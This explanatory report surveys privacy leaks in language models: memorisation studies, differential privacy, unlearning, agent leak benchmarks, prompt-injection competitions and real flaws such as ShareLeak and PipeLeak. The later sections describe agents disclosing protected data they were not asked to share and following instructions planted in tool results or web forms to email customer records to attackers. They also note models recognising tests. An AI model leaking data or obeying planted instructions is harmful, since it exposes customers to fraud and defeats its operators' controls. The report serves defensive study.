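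Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found, in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, that an email address missed by filtering can put people other than its owner at risk, and that the risk depends on other people's data as well as on how often the address occurs.

Researchers inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia articles, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on those articles. They had first checked that the original model didn't produce these addresses in response to their prompts. During training, they saved a copy of the model at regular intervals and prompted each copy with 25,000 short, random snippets of web text. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared anywhere in the output.

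The model produced some addresses soon after training on them, but later stopped producing some of these. It produced others only after training on more text. Borkar and colleagues call this delayed effect "assisted memorization", and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments. A company could therefore test its model right after adding customer data, find no leak, and then cause one by fine-tuning the model on other data.

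To test whether these addresses only needed more training of any kind, the researchers took four of them and repeated the training several times with different text in between. The addresses became extractable in only about 36% of the repeats, so the content of the later text mattered.

The researchers found that the cause was overlap between word fragments, or tokens. A model writes an email address as a series of tokens, many of them parts of names. Suppose it has trained once on the invented address dana.kowalczyk@example.com and learned it weakly. If it later trains on a page about a different Kowalczyk, it becomes more likely to follow "kow" with the rest of the surname, which may be just enough for it to output the full address.

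Borkar and colleagues tested this by deleting the later passages that contained names from the affected email addresses, then repeating that stretch of training. Of the 177 addresses that had surfaced late, only 10 surfaced again. They also built a simple statistical model to predict which of several people with the same first name would have their address exposed. About 94% of the addresses it picked had surfaced, and it picked 87% of all those that did. The most useful predictor was the number of pairs of neighbouring tokens that an address shared with the newly added text. A filter that masks email addresses but not names would therefore leave in the data much of the text that triggers exposure.

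The same researchers then tested what happens when a company adds more people's data and retrains. They trained ten separate models, the first on 10% of a pool of addresses, the second on 20%, and so on up to 100%. Doubling the data from half of the pool to all of it raised the number of addresses they extracted about fivefold, from 57 to 283. Extraction of the first 10% of addresses, which were in every dataset, also rose by a factor of up to 7.5 as the researchers added the others. These figures come from sampling the output at random. The increase was smaller when the model always chose the most probable token.

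Removing some people's data could also expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again, and used the same prompts. The retrained model no longer revealed the deleted addresses, but it revealed new ones. They repeated the process, and the fourth retrained model was the first to reveal no new addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new people. The researchers then trained five more models on unchanged data. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal, so random differences between training runs don't explain the effect.

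Adding data and removing data can both expose someone new, probably for different reasons. In the removal experiment, the model always chose the most probable token, so each prompt could produce only one continuation. Once the most strongly memorised address was gone, another could take its place. The newly exposed addresses were already easier for the original fine-tuned model to predict than addresses that never came out, which fits this explanation. A company that deletes data on request should therefore test the retrained model for everyone's data, including that of people who made no request.

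Card numbers may behave differently from email addresses, the only data the researchers tested. Two customers of the same bank can share the first eight digits, but knowing one customer's number doesn't help predict another's account digits. The researchers suggest testing card numbers in future work.

### From small models to large ones

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a few million tokens of fine-tuning data is tiny by commercial standards, but the direction of these results doesn't seem to be limited to small models. Borkar and colleagues also saw late-surfacing addresses in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, and the effect was weaker in the smaller versions of GPT-2. In Lukas and colleagues' tests on court cases, the share of personal details extracted rose from 9% for the smallest GPT-2 to 23% for GPT-2 Large, though on the Enron emails it rose only from 6% to 7%.

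Furukawa and Oprea's fine-tuning attack worked better on larger models too. They measured how often a person's correct email address was among the attacker's best five guesses, before and after fine-tuning on conversations that included the address. Fine-tuning made no real difference for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, but it raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points for the version with 7 billion and by 13.8 for the one with 14 billion. They also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, through its public interface. An attacker who knew only a person's name then had the right email address among 50 guesses 13.2% of the time, up from 5.5% before fine-tuning.

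Fine-tuning on personal data is a risk for large models too. Pre-training differs because any one address makes up a far smaller part of the data. The sevenfold increase comes from a setting where the researchers put an address into every passage, so there is no good reason to expect a similar increase in a commercial chatbot.

### Differential privacy

Masking works only on the personal data that a detector finds. Differential privacy treats every record alike, so it also protects details that a filter missed. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outcomes O,

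Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

An outcome here is a trained model, and O could be the set of all models that would answer a given prompt with a particular person's account number. The inequality limits how much including that person's record in the training data can raise the probability of producing such a model. A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the limit stricter, and δ (delta) is a small extra probability that the limit allows.

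Developers usually limit what a model can reveal about any one record by changing each training step. The program works out how each record would shift the weights, shrinks any shift that exceeds a fixed size, adds the shifts together, and adds random noise. The size limit keeps any single record from moving the weights far, and the noise obscures the small effect it still has.

Suppose a model trained without a person's record has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving out their nine-digit account number in an attack. If ε is 2, training on the record can multiply that chance by at most e², to about 7.4 in a billion, plus δ. The same factor applies to longer attacks. If a million guesses would succeed one time in 1,000 without the record, they would succeed at most about 7.4 times in 1,000 with it, plus δ.

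δ matters for rare secrets. With a δ of one in 100,000, the inequality would allow a chance of guessing the secret 10,000 times higher than the original one in a billion, whatever the value of ε.

Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If the account number appears in ten records, the inequality applies once per record, and the factor becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million. Multiplying one in a billion by that factor gives an upper bound of nearly one half. The next table uses ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the values in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on a language model it trained this way.

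| Records containing the number | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 133 million |
| 2 | 1 in 18 million |
| 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 49% |
| 11 | No limit |

Protection therefore depends on what counts as a record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A number that appears ten times within one sequence has the full protection of a single record, while a number on ten separate pages has almost none. Google also deliberately repeated some documents to give certain sources more weight. Most went into the training mixture fewer than three times, but some went in up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

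Lukas and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a difference between who contributed a text and whom it is about. If several people write about the same woman's cancer diagnosis, differential privacy can hide whether any one of them contributed to the dataset, but the model may still learn the diagnosis from their texts together. A developer could treat all the texts about one person as a single record, but would first have to identify them. If the developer instead assumed a worst-case number of texts, the noise required would make the model far less useful.

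These limits are worst cases, and measured leaks are much smaller. Lukas and colleagues used an ε of 8, at which the guarantee for a one-in-a-billion secret disappears with three copies. Yet the protected models leaked repeated details about a tenth as often as the unprotected ones. They never leaked a detail that occurred only once, or any real phone number from the Enron emails. They did leak some email addresses, which often resemble their owners' names. For repeated data, differential privacy thus worked much better in these tests than it guarantees, but only the guarantee holds against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

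### VaultGemma and the cost in ability

Most uses of differential privacy cover only fine-tuning, which leaves the pre-training data unprotected. Google applied it to all of VaultGemma's training. The model has 1 billion weights and learned from the same 13 trillion tokens of text as Gemma 2, a Google model trained without differential privacy. Each training step used about half a million sequences, because the noise that differential privacy adds does less damage when spread over more data.

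To test VaultGemma for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from its training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no exact copies and no near copies, which could differ by up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised a measurable amount. Google had filtered some personal information out of VaultGemma's training data, but it used the same filters for Gemma 2, so filtering alone doesn't explain the difference. VaultGemma's small size may also have reduced memorisation.

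The privacy protection made the model much less capable. The next table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with a 2019 GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

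Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. When it was released, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with differential privacy throughout. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, a September 2026 study by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, still used VaultGemma as its example of private pre-training.

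The low trivia score reflects the main difficulty with differential privacy, which hinders a model from learning any fact that occurs in only a few records, whether it is an account number or a piece of trivia. Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained this way generates false facts rather than leaving out the ones it failed to learn.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on specific topics, and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. On recent AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after fine-tuning with differential privacy at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε of 8. Without any fine-tuning on these articles, 32.9% were correct, so the model gained nothing from them at an ε of 8. The differences are small, and the one between ordinary fine-tuning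 and an ε of 16 could be chance. Human reviewers saw a larger gap in the better articles, where the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. VaultGemma also made more false statements than the ordinary Gemma models.

The noise seems to spread the model's probability over more next tokens, which makes wrong answers more likely. The researchers also varied how often a fact occurred in the training data. A model trained with differential privacy learned the fact only after several repetitions, and under the strictest privacy settings the model didn't learn it even at the highest frequency they tried. A bank could therefore use differential privacy when fine-tuning how a chatbot answers without much loss, but it might do better to put rarely mentioned facts, such as the terms of an unusual account, in the chatbot's context.

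### Removing data from a finished model

Unlearning methods spare a developer from retraining a large model for every deletion request, but the removed material often comes back.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on an unwanted topic and tries to leave everything else alone. The study dealt with biology knowledge that might help someone make a weapon, rather than personal data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all of the text and some after removing documents on the dangerous topics. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The researchers then applied circuit breaking to some of the models trained on all of the text.

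At first, both the filtered models and the models with circuit breaking scored far lower on questions about the dangerous topics and about as well as before on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. According to the paper's review of earlier work, attackers can consistently undo other methods of suppressing knowledge within several hundred steps.

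Recovering suppressed data this way requires fine-tuning the model, which is easy if the weights are public. But the Wikipedia result suggests that a company could also bring the data back by accident through a routine update. A test right after unlearning would not reveal this risk.

O'Brien and colleagues' results don't show how easily a suppressed card number would return. Filtering should have an even bigger advantage for card numbers, because an attacker can teach a filtered model biology from other books but can't find a particular customer's card number in other text. If the filter removed every copy, only someone who already has the number could put it back. If it missed a copy, the model may have memorized the number, which is the problem unlearning was meant to solve.

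### Data in the context

Cleaning the training data doesn't stop a model from copying what is in its context. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat the openings of 6,000 Wikipedia entries, it exactly copied 70.1% of those from its training data and 70.6% of those written later.

O'Brien and colleagues found the same limit for technical knowledge. They used a language model to help write 1,000 questions about biology papers, then asked models each question with and without the paper's abstract in the context. With the abstract, models trained on data with the subject removed answered well, like the models trained on everything, so filtering made little difference when the context contained the answer.

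This experiment didn't include personal data, but Furukawa and Oprea's masked models are similar to a shop's chatbot. They were trained on conversations with many of the names and addresses blanked out. When a user included such details in a request, most of the models' answers still used them instead of placeholders. The remaining answers failed to do what the user wanted, which hardly counts as protecting privacy.

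A developer could try to train a model not to use certain information in its context. Circuit breaking did this for biology, where models trained with it answered the questions poorly even when given the abstract. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a supplied abstract. For personal data, such a defence would also interfere with ordinary work, because a shop's chatbot has to read a customer's address to say where a parcel is going.

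O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model's ability to read information from its context can be an advantage when a company controls access to the model. The company can keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights, store it in a database, and let the model look it up only for users the company trusts. A shop could do the same with customer records.

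## Tests of whether chatbots keep secrets they have been shown

A chatbot can repeat a card number exactly even if the number appears only once in its context. Once it has started writing the number, it can copy the remaining digits from the customer's record.

If a shop's system prompt forbids its chatbot to reveal card numbers, the model is less likely to write one out, but it can still copy any number in its context. Because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, other text in the context can weaken the rule.

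The shop's chatbot could leak the number in three ways. It might misjudge who may know the number, for example by including the whole order record in a message to a courier. An impostor might manipulate it in conversation, which is called direct prompt injection. Or a stranger might hide instructions in an email or web page that the chatbot reads while working for somebody else, which is called indirect prompt injection. The first kind of leak involves no attacker, so a program that detects attacks would not prevent it.

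### Misjudging who may know

Most tests of misjudgement rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that information should be shared only in ways that the norms of its original setting allow. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient can reasonably share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A test therefore has to specify who may receive the data, not just mark it as secret.

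In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) built an early test of whether chatbots keep secrets, with four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the chatbot rates how sensitive people would consider a type of information, such as a Social Security number. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.8 with those of human participants.

The third level uses 270 short stories in which one character confides in another, who later has a good reason to tell a third. In one, Emma knows that Oliver once had a rare blood disease, and then Jack tells her that he has the same disease and is frightened. The model is instructed to consider privacy norms and has to write what Emma should say. GPT-4 revealed the secret 22% of the time and ChatGPT 93%. GPT-4's correlation with human judgements fell to 0.1.

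At the hardest level, several people in a meeting discuss a colleague's health and agree that she should not hear about it. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as how much money is left. The colleague then joins the meeting, and afterwards the model writes a summary for all attendees or a list of tasks for her. The meetings contained no trick or attack, but GPT-4 passed on the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, again despite instructions to protect privacy. These percentages are rough because the test used only 20 transcripts, made by combining five secrets with four pieces of public information.

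A model that gives the right answer when asked about privacy may still leak data while carrying out a task. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes 2025 research on this gap between judgement and behaviour. More recent tests therefore give an agent a task and check what it sends to whom.

In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest tests. They filled simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Google Docs, Slack and PayPal, with invented data and gave agents 936 office tasks. Each task had a list of details that certain people should not receive. The agents did not see the list, and no task asked for those details. In one example, a recruiter wants to update a hiring manager about a candidate. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check in the files and sent sensitive parts of it with the update.

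The table shows how often each agent leaked at least one protected detail. Several models appear more than once because the researchers tested them with different agent software, which runs the model and connects it to the tools.

| Model | Agent software | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
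| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | Google ADK | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Google ADK | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google ADK | 93.7% | 97.5% |
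| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All twelve agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so poor task performance does not explain the highest leak rates. The agent software also affected leakage. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher with OpenClaw than with Claude Code.

The rates are this high partly because Guo and colleagues wanted a stress test. They reworded ordinary requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a report that readers could understand without any other document. They then kept only the tasks in which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. The table is useful for comparing agents under this kind of pressure, though the selection may bias the comparison against models similar to GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not measure how often agents leak data in ordinary office work, where leaks are presumably much less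 frequent.

Running each task five times raised the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code leaked at least once to 46%. If every run of every task had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, that share would have been about 86% (1 − 0.675⁵). The leaks were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, so a company could find many of the tasks on which its own agent leaks by running each one a few times.

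The twelve agents leaked a smaller share of card details than of most other protected data. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details, compared with 29.4% of Social Security numbers, 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The agents based on Claude and GPT-6 were generally better at protecting card numbers and passwords. Card numbers are probably easier to protect because they look sensitive wherever they appear, while the sensitivity of a travel booking depends on the message. A filter on outgoing email would have the same difficulty, because it can't easily detect that a hiring manager should not learn where a candidate is going on holiday.

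*CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on 125 invented workplace scenarios and reports significantly more leaks in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates. Messages to people outside the company generally leaked less than internal ones. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents are more likely to disclose sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

Leak rates from different tests are hard to compare because researchers count different things as leaks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that AgentDAM, a 2025 test of web agents, counts any use of the sensitive data, whoever receives it. Guo and colleagues count only disclosures to someone on a task's list of prohibited recipients. They used another language model to identify these, and it agreed with human reviewers on 46 of 50 tasks.

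### Users who manipulate the chatbot

The best evidence on manipulation comes from competitions, because people trying to win money work hard to invent attacks that a fixed list would not include. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these made an agent break its rules.

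Some tasks involved confidential data. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the participant, posing as one patient, had to obtain another's record. Through conversation, participants succeeded in 7.8% of sessions on confidential-data tasks, compared with 4.2% for getting agents to take forbidden actions and 4.8% for getting them to produce forbidden content. When participants could instead plant text in material that the agent read, their success rate on confidential data rose to 29.8%. The rate for both methods combined was 17.1%.

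These percentages are shares of sessions, not of individual attempts. Across all tasks, the participants succeeded in only about 3.4% of their 1.8 million attempts, but an attacker usually needs just one success. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per task, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the tasks. With ten, most models broke their rules on nearly all the tasks. Attackers with no successful examples to copy would probably need more tries.

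The medical clerk's task also shows how much the results of such a test depend on the system around the model. The lookup tool would return the record for any patient number, and only written instructions told the agent to look up no one but the current user. If the database had blocked requests for other patients' records, a participant who fully persuaded the model would still have received nothing. The competition therefore measures how well models follow confidentiality rules under attack, and a clinic with proper access controls should protect its records much better.

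*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a smaller contest with 217 active players in September 2025. The success rate was about 75% on challenges to extract data and 83% on challenges to manipulate the model's output. About 98% of players solved the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. These rates describe what players achieved over ten days, so they can't be compared with rates per attempt.

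### Instructions hidden in other people's text

A banking agent can leak a customer's data even if the customer does nothing wrong, because someone else wrote part of what the agent reads. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, using an agent that carried out tasks such as making payments and summarising transactions at an invented bank. One of the agent's tools returned text containing a planted request to email an attacker some of the customer's details, which the agent had already seen while doing its job.

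The researchers tested six models on 16 tasks, with four versions of the planted request. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time for most models and 40% for Llama 4. Every model except Llama 4 refused every time the attacker asked only for the customer's password, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent other details, such as the account balance and address, in 93% of cases when asked for them.

Some models also withheld the password but sent the less sensitive details. When the request combined the password with one other detail, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 revealed the password, in three and two of the 16 tasks respectively. With two other details, four of the six models revealed it at least once. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern with other highly sensitive data and think safety training explains the refusals. Similarly, Guo and colleagues' results on card numbers showed that agents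 were most careful with data that looks sensitive on its own. This caution does not protect customers when less sensitive details, such as their address and balance, are sent to a fraudster.

The researchers then added 32 tasks of their own and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The attack succeeded about 15% of the time. It worked better when the customer had asked for account information or security settings than when they wanted to make a payment, perhaps because a request for personal details looked more like part of the task.

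Testing only the original 16 tasks would also have made two defences seem more effective than they are. On those 16, both reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4o to zero. One is a detector that scans tool results for planted instructions, and the other repeats the customer's request after every tool call. On all 48 tasks, both let some leaks through. The detector still stopped nearly all leaks, but it also prevented the agent from completing many legitimate tasks.

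Those six models date from 2023 to 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later Gray Swan competition, which tested 13 newer models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant text that would make an agent do something harmful and then hide it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as shop or bank software were the easiest targets. Attempts against them succeeded 4.8% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

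These figures cover many kinds of harmful action, including hiding an urgent email, so they are not leak rates. They are also much lower than the 29.8% from the earlier competition, but this doesn't prove that models have improved that much, because the earlier figure was per session and only for confidential data, and participants did not have to hide what they had done. Concealment is an odd requirement for a leak, since the data is exposed whether or not the user notices. Without that requirement, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts.

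In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can send several emails and adjust them to the agent's replies might succeed more often.

Reasoning before answering seems to help only a little. In the 2025 competition, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to manipulate and had a negligible effect on OpenAI's o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition, 30% worked on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons first and 35% on the version that doesn't. Switching models is not a complete solution either. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of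 the other models.

### Developers' own figures

Some system cards, the reports AI companies publish on how they tested a new model, now include success rates for prompt injection. OpenAI added such figures to its GPT-5.6 card in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the other two versions. If each malicious email had a 3.77% chance of working, someone who sent 27 different ones could expect about one to succeed.

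OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. OpenAI describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results for a single model can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external benchmark from Gray Swan.

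These figures count all attacks that achieved their goal, whatever it was, so none of them is a leak rate for personal data. Comparing developers is also difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker planted text in 85 recorded agent sessions and replayed them on the model under test. The report warns that a model may behave unpredictably when it takes over another model's session, and that Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. A good score may therefore show only that the model resists attacks designed for Claude.

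### Invented secrets and simulated tools

Researchers use invented people so that nobody has to risk a real medical record in a competition, but someone then has to decide what those people would want to keep private. Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each disclosure from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and kept it only if all three objected. Human reviewers agreed with 94.3% of the resulting labels in a sample. This procedure selects clear cases. Real disclosures are often less clear, because employees might differ, for example, in whom they would tell about a pregnancy. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't fully capture such personal expectations.

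Simulated tools leave out most of what surrounds a model in a real company. A shop can require a password before any lookup, limit how many questions a customer asks, and block suspicious accounts, but the rates above do not account for these protections. Real systems can also be riskier than the simulations. An employee's mailbox may hold ten years of messages, including personal data the company has forgotten about, while a typical task from Guo and colleagues involved only two or three applications.

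A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and asks readers to consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness. The same caution seems sensible for privacy tests, where a model might recognise the test from invented names and an implausibly convenient secret.

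The tests also can't show how many leaks to expect in a year. That depends on how often people ask real chatbots for information they shouldn't have and how often strangers plant text for agents to find, and a simulation can't measure either.

### Document stores and saved memories

Many companies connect a chatbot to a document store. When someone asks a question, the software searches the store for relevant passages and adds them to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. All three failures can affect any document the search returns. If the software searches with the company's access rights instead of the user's, it may add a confidential file to the context for a user who isn't allowed to open it.

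A document store can give away information even if the chatbot never quotes a private passage in full. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an attack that reveals whether a particular record is in the store:

1. The attacker starts with a complete record, such as a question that a patient sent to a clinic and the doctor's answer.
2. The attacker sends the chatbot the first part, the question.
3. If the record is in the store, the search will probably find it, and the chatbot's reply will resemble the doctor's answer. Otherwise the model has to answer from general knowledge, and the reply will usually be less similar.
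4. A small program, which the attacker has trained on records known to be in the store or absent from it, uses the similarity and the predictability of the reply to decide.

The attacker already has the text, so the attack reveals only that the clinic holds it. That can still be sensitive if it shows that someone is a patient there. Masking names in the store would probably not prevent the attack, because it compares the wording of the whole answer. Makhlouf and colleagues found that success depends strongly on the documents and the method of attack, and they recommend that companies with searchable stores make this attack one of the first things they test for.

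Saved memories, the notes a chatbot keeps about its user, can also bring old data back into the context. A detail that someone mentioned once while asking about a medical symptom can reappear there months later, when the chatbot is helping with a job application or reading an email from a stranger.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined real memories instead of invented ones. Eighty regular ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR's right of access and donated it to the study. The data contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. Of these memories, 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. About 7% contained data in the law's special categories, such as health or religion, and health was the most common of these. Among the participants, 35% had health information in their saved memories.

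OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information of this kind unless the user asks it to. Dash and colleagues searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and found an explicit request for only 84 of the 2,050 memories, or 4%. Their example search words are all English, although more than half of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests.

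The percentages for personal data are also approximate. GPT-4o labelled the memories, and in a sample of 100 its labels matched those of human reviewers 74% of the time. The two reviewers matched each other 88% of the time. All the participants had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, and people who use it less probably have fewer saved memories. The study counted what ChatGPT had saved but did not test whether any of it later reached the wrong person.

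Filtering the notes before saving them would remove some of the risk. A filter could catch names, which appeared in 41% of the memories with personal data, or a card number if a user had pasted one into the chat. But 52% of all the memories described something psychological, such as a user's fear of failing at a big career decision, which a filter for names and numbers would miss. Dash and colleagues instead trained models to reword a user's question before it reaches the chatbot. In their tests, more than 94% of the reworded questions no longer linked the sensitive information to the user but still asked for much the same thing.

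## Demonstrations and leaks in real products

Security researchers have also attacked commercial products, usually by setting up their own agent and filling it with invented customer records. These tests are closer to a real company's system than the simulations are, because the software between the model and the data is a product that companies use.

### A travel agent that gave out card details

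Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product that lets employees build agents without writing code. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable describes an agent it built with Copilot Studio for an imaginary travel business. The agent could create reservations, look them up by number and change them. The reservations were in a file on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing company documents, and Tenable had invented all the customers and card details in it. According to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, the agent's written rules required it to verify customers' identities before disclosing anything.

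The researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned the card details for all three. They had given it a tool that fetches one reservation instead of a list, expecting this to limit each customer to a single record, but the agent used the tool several times. The tool accepted any reservation number, and nothing outside the model checked whether the reservation belonged to the person asking.

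That missing check mattered more than the wording of the request. Tenable could have written a stricter rule, but a customer can usually find another way to ask. The agent first refused to list its tools, but listed them all when the researchers reworded the request. As with the medical clerk in the 2025 Gray Swan competition, an ownership check in the lookup tool would have protected other people's records even if someone persuaded the agent to look them up. The travel agent also had no obvious need to see card details to change someone's dates.

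In Tenable's account, the researchers got the data by asking for several reservations, which took "no tricks, no hacks". The account describes prompt injection only for listing the agent's tools and for changing the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, although Tenable's headline attributes the leak to a "simple prompt injection" and Ynetnews reports that the researchers tricked the agent into it. A detector that looks for prompt injection would probably not have flagged the request for reservations. A filter on the agent's answers might have masked the card numbers, but the other customers' bookings would still have leaked.

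The test affected no real customers, and it does not show that any travel company runs an agent like this one. Tenable designed the agent, its tools and its rules, and ends the article by recommending its own product for securing AI systems. Its advice, such as splitting up data stores and restricting which fields an agent can edit, is mostly for companies that build agents. The article does not describe a patch from Microsoft.

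### Instructions planted in web forms

An attacker can also steal data without talking to the agent. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes two flaws, published by the start-up Capsule Security in April 2026, that let a stranger do this by filling in a form.

The first flaw, which Capsule named ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio agents that process forms submitted through SharePoint. The software put the contents of a form into the same text as the agent's own instructions, so a comment that looked like a system message could override those instructions. In Capsule's test, the agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to an outside address. The data at risk included names, addresses and phone numbers.

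Two safeguards failed to stop it. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data. Data loss prevention software, which is meant to keep sensitive data from leaving a company, was not triggered because the agent was allowed to send email through Outlook.

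Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026 with no action needed from customers. Microsoft's official record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation as of 24 January. VentureBeat's article describes data leaving only during Capsule's testing and reports no successful attack on the patched version. Its headline could suggest that the patch failed, however, and Claw Times reported that it had.

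The second flaw, PipeLeak, was in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for agents that work with customer records. The attacker hides instructions in an enquiry submitted through a public form for potential customers. When an employee later asks the agent to review that enquiry, the agent follows the instructions, retrieves other people's records and emails them out. Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee saw no sign that any data had left.

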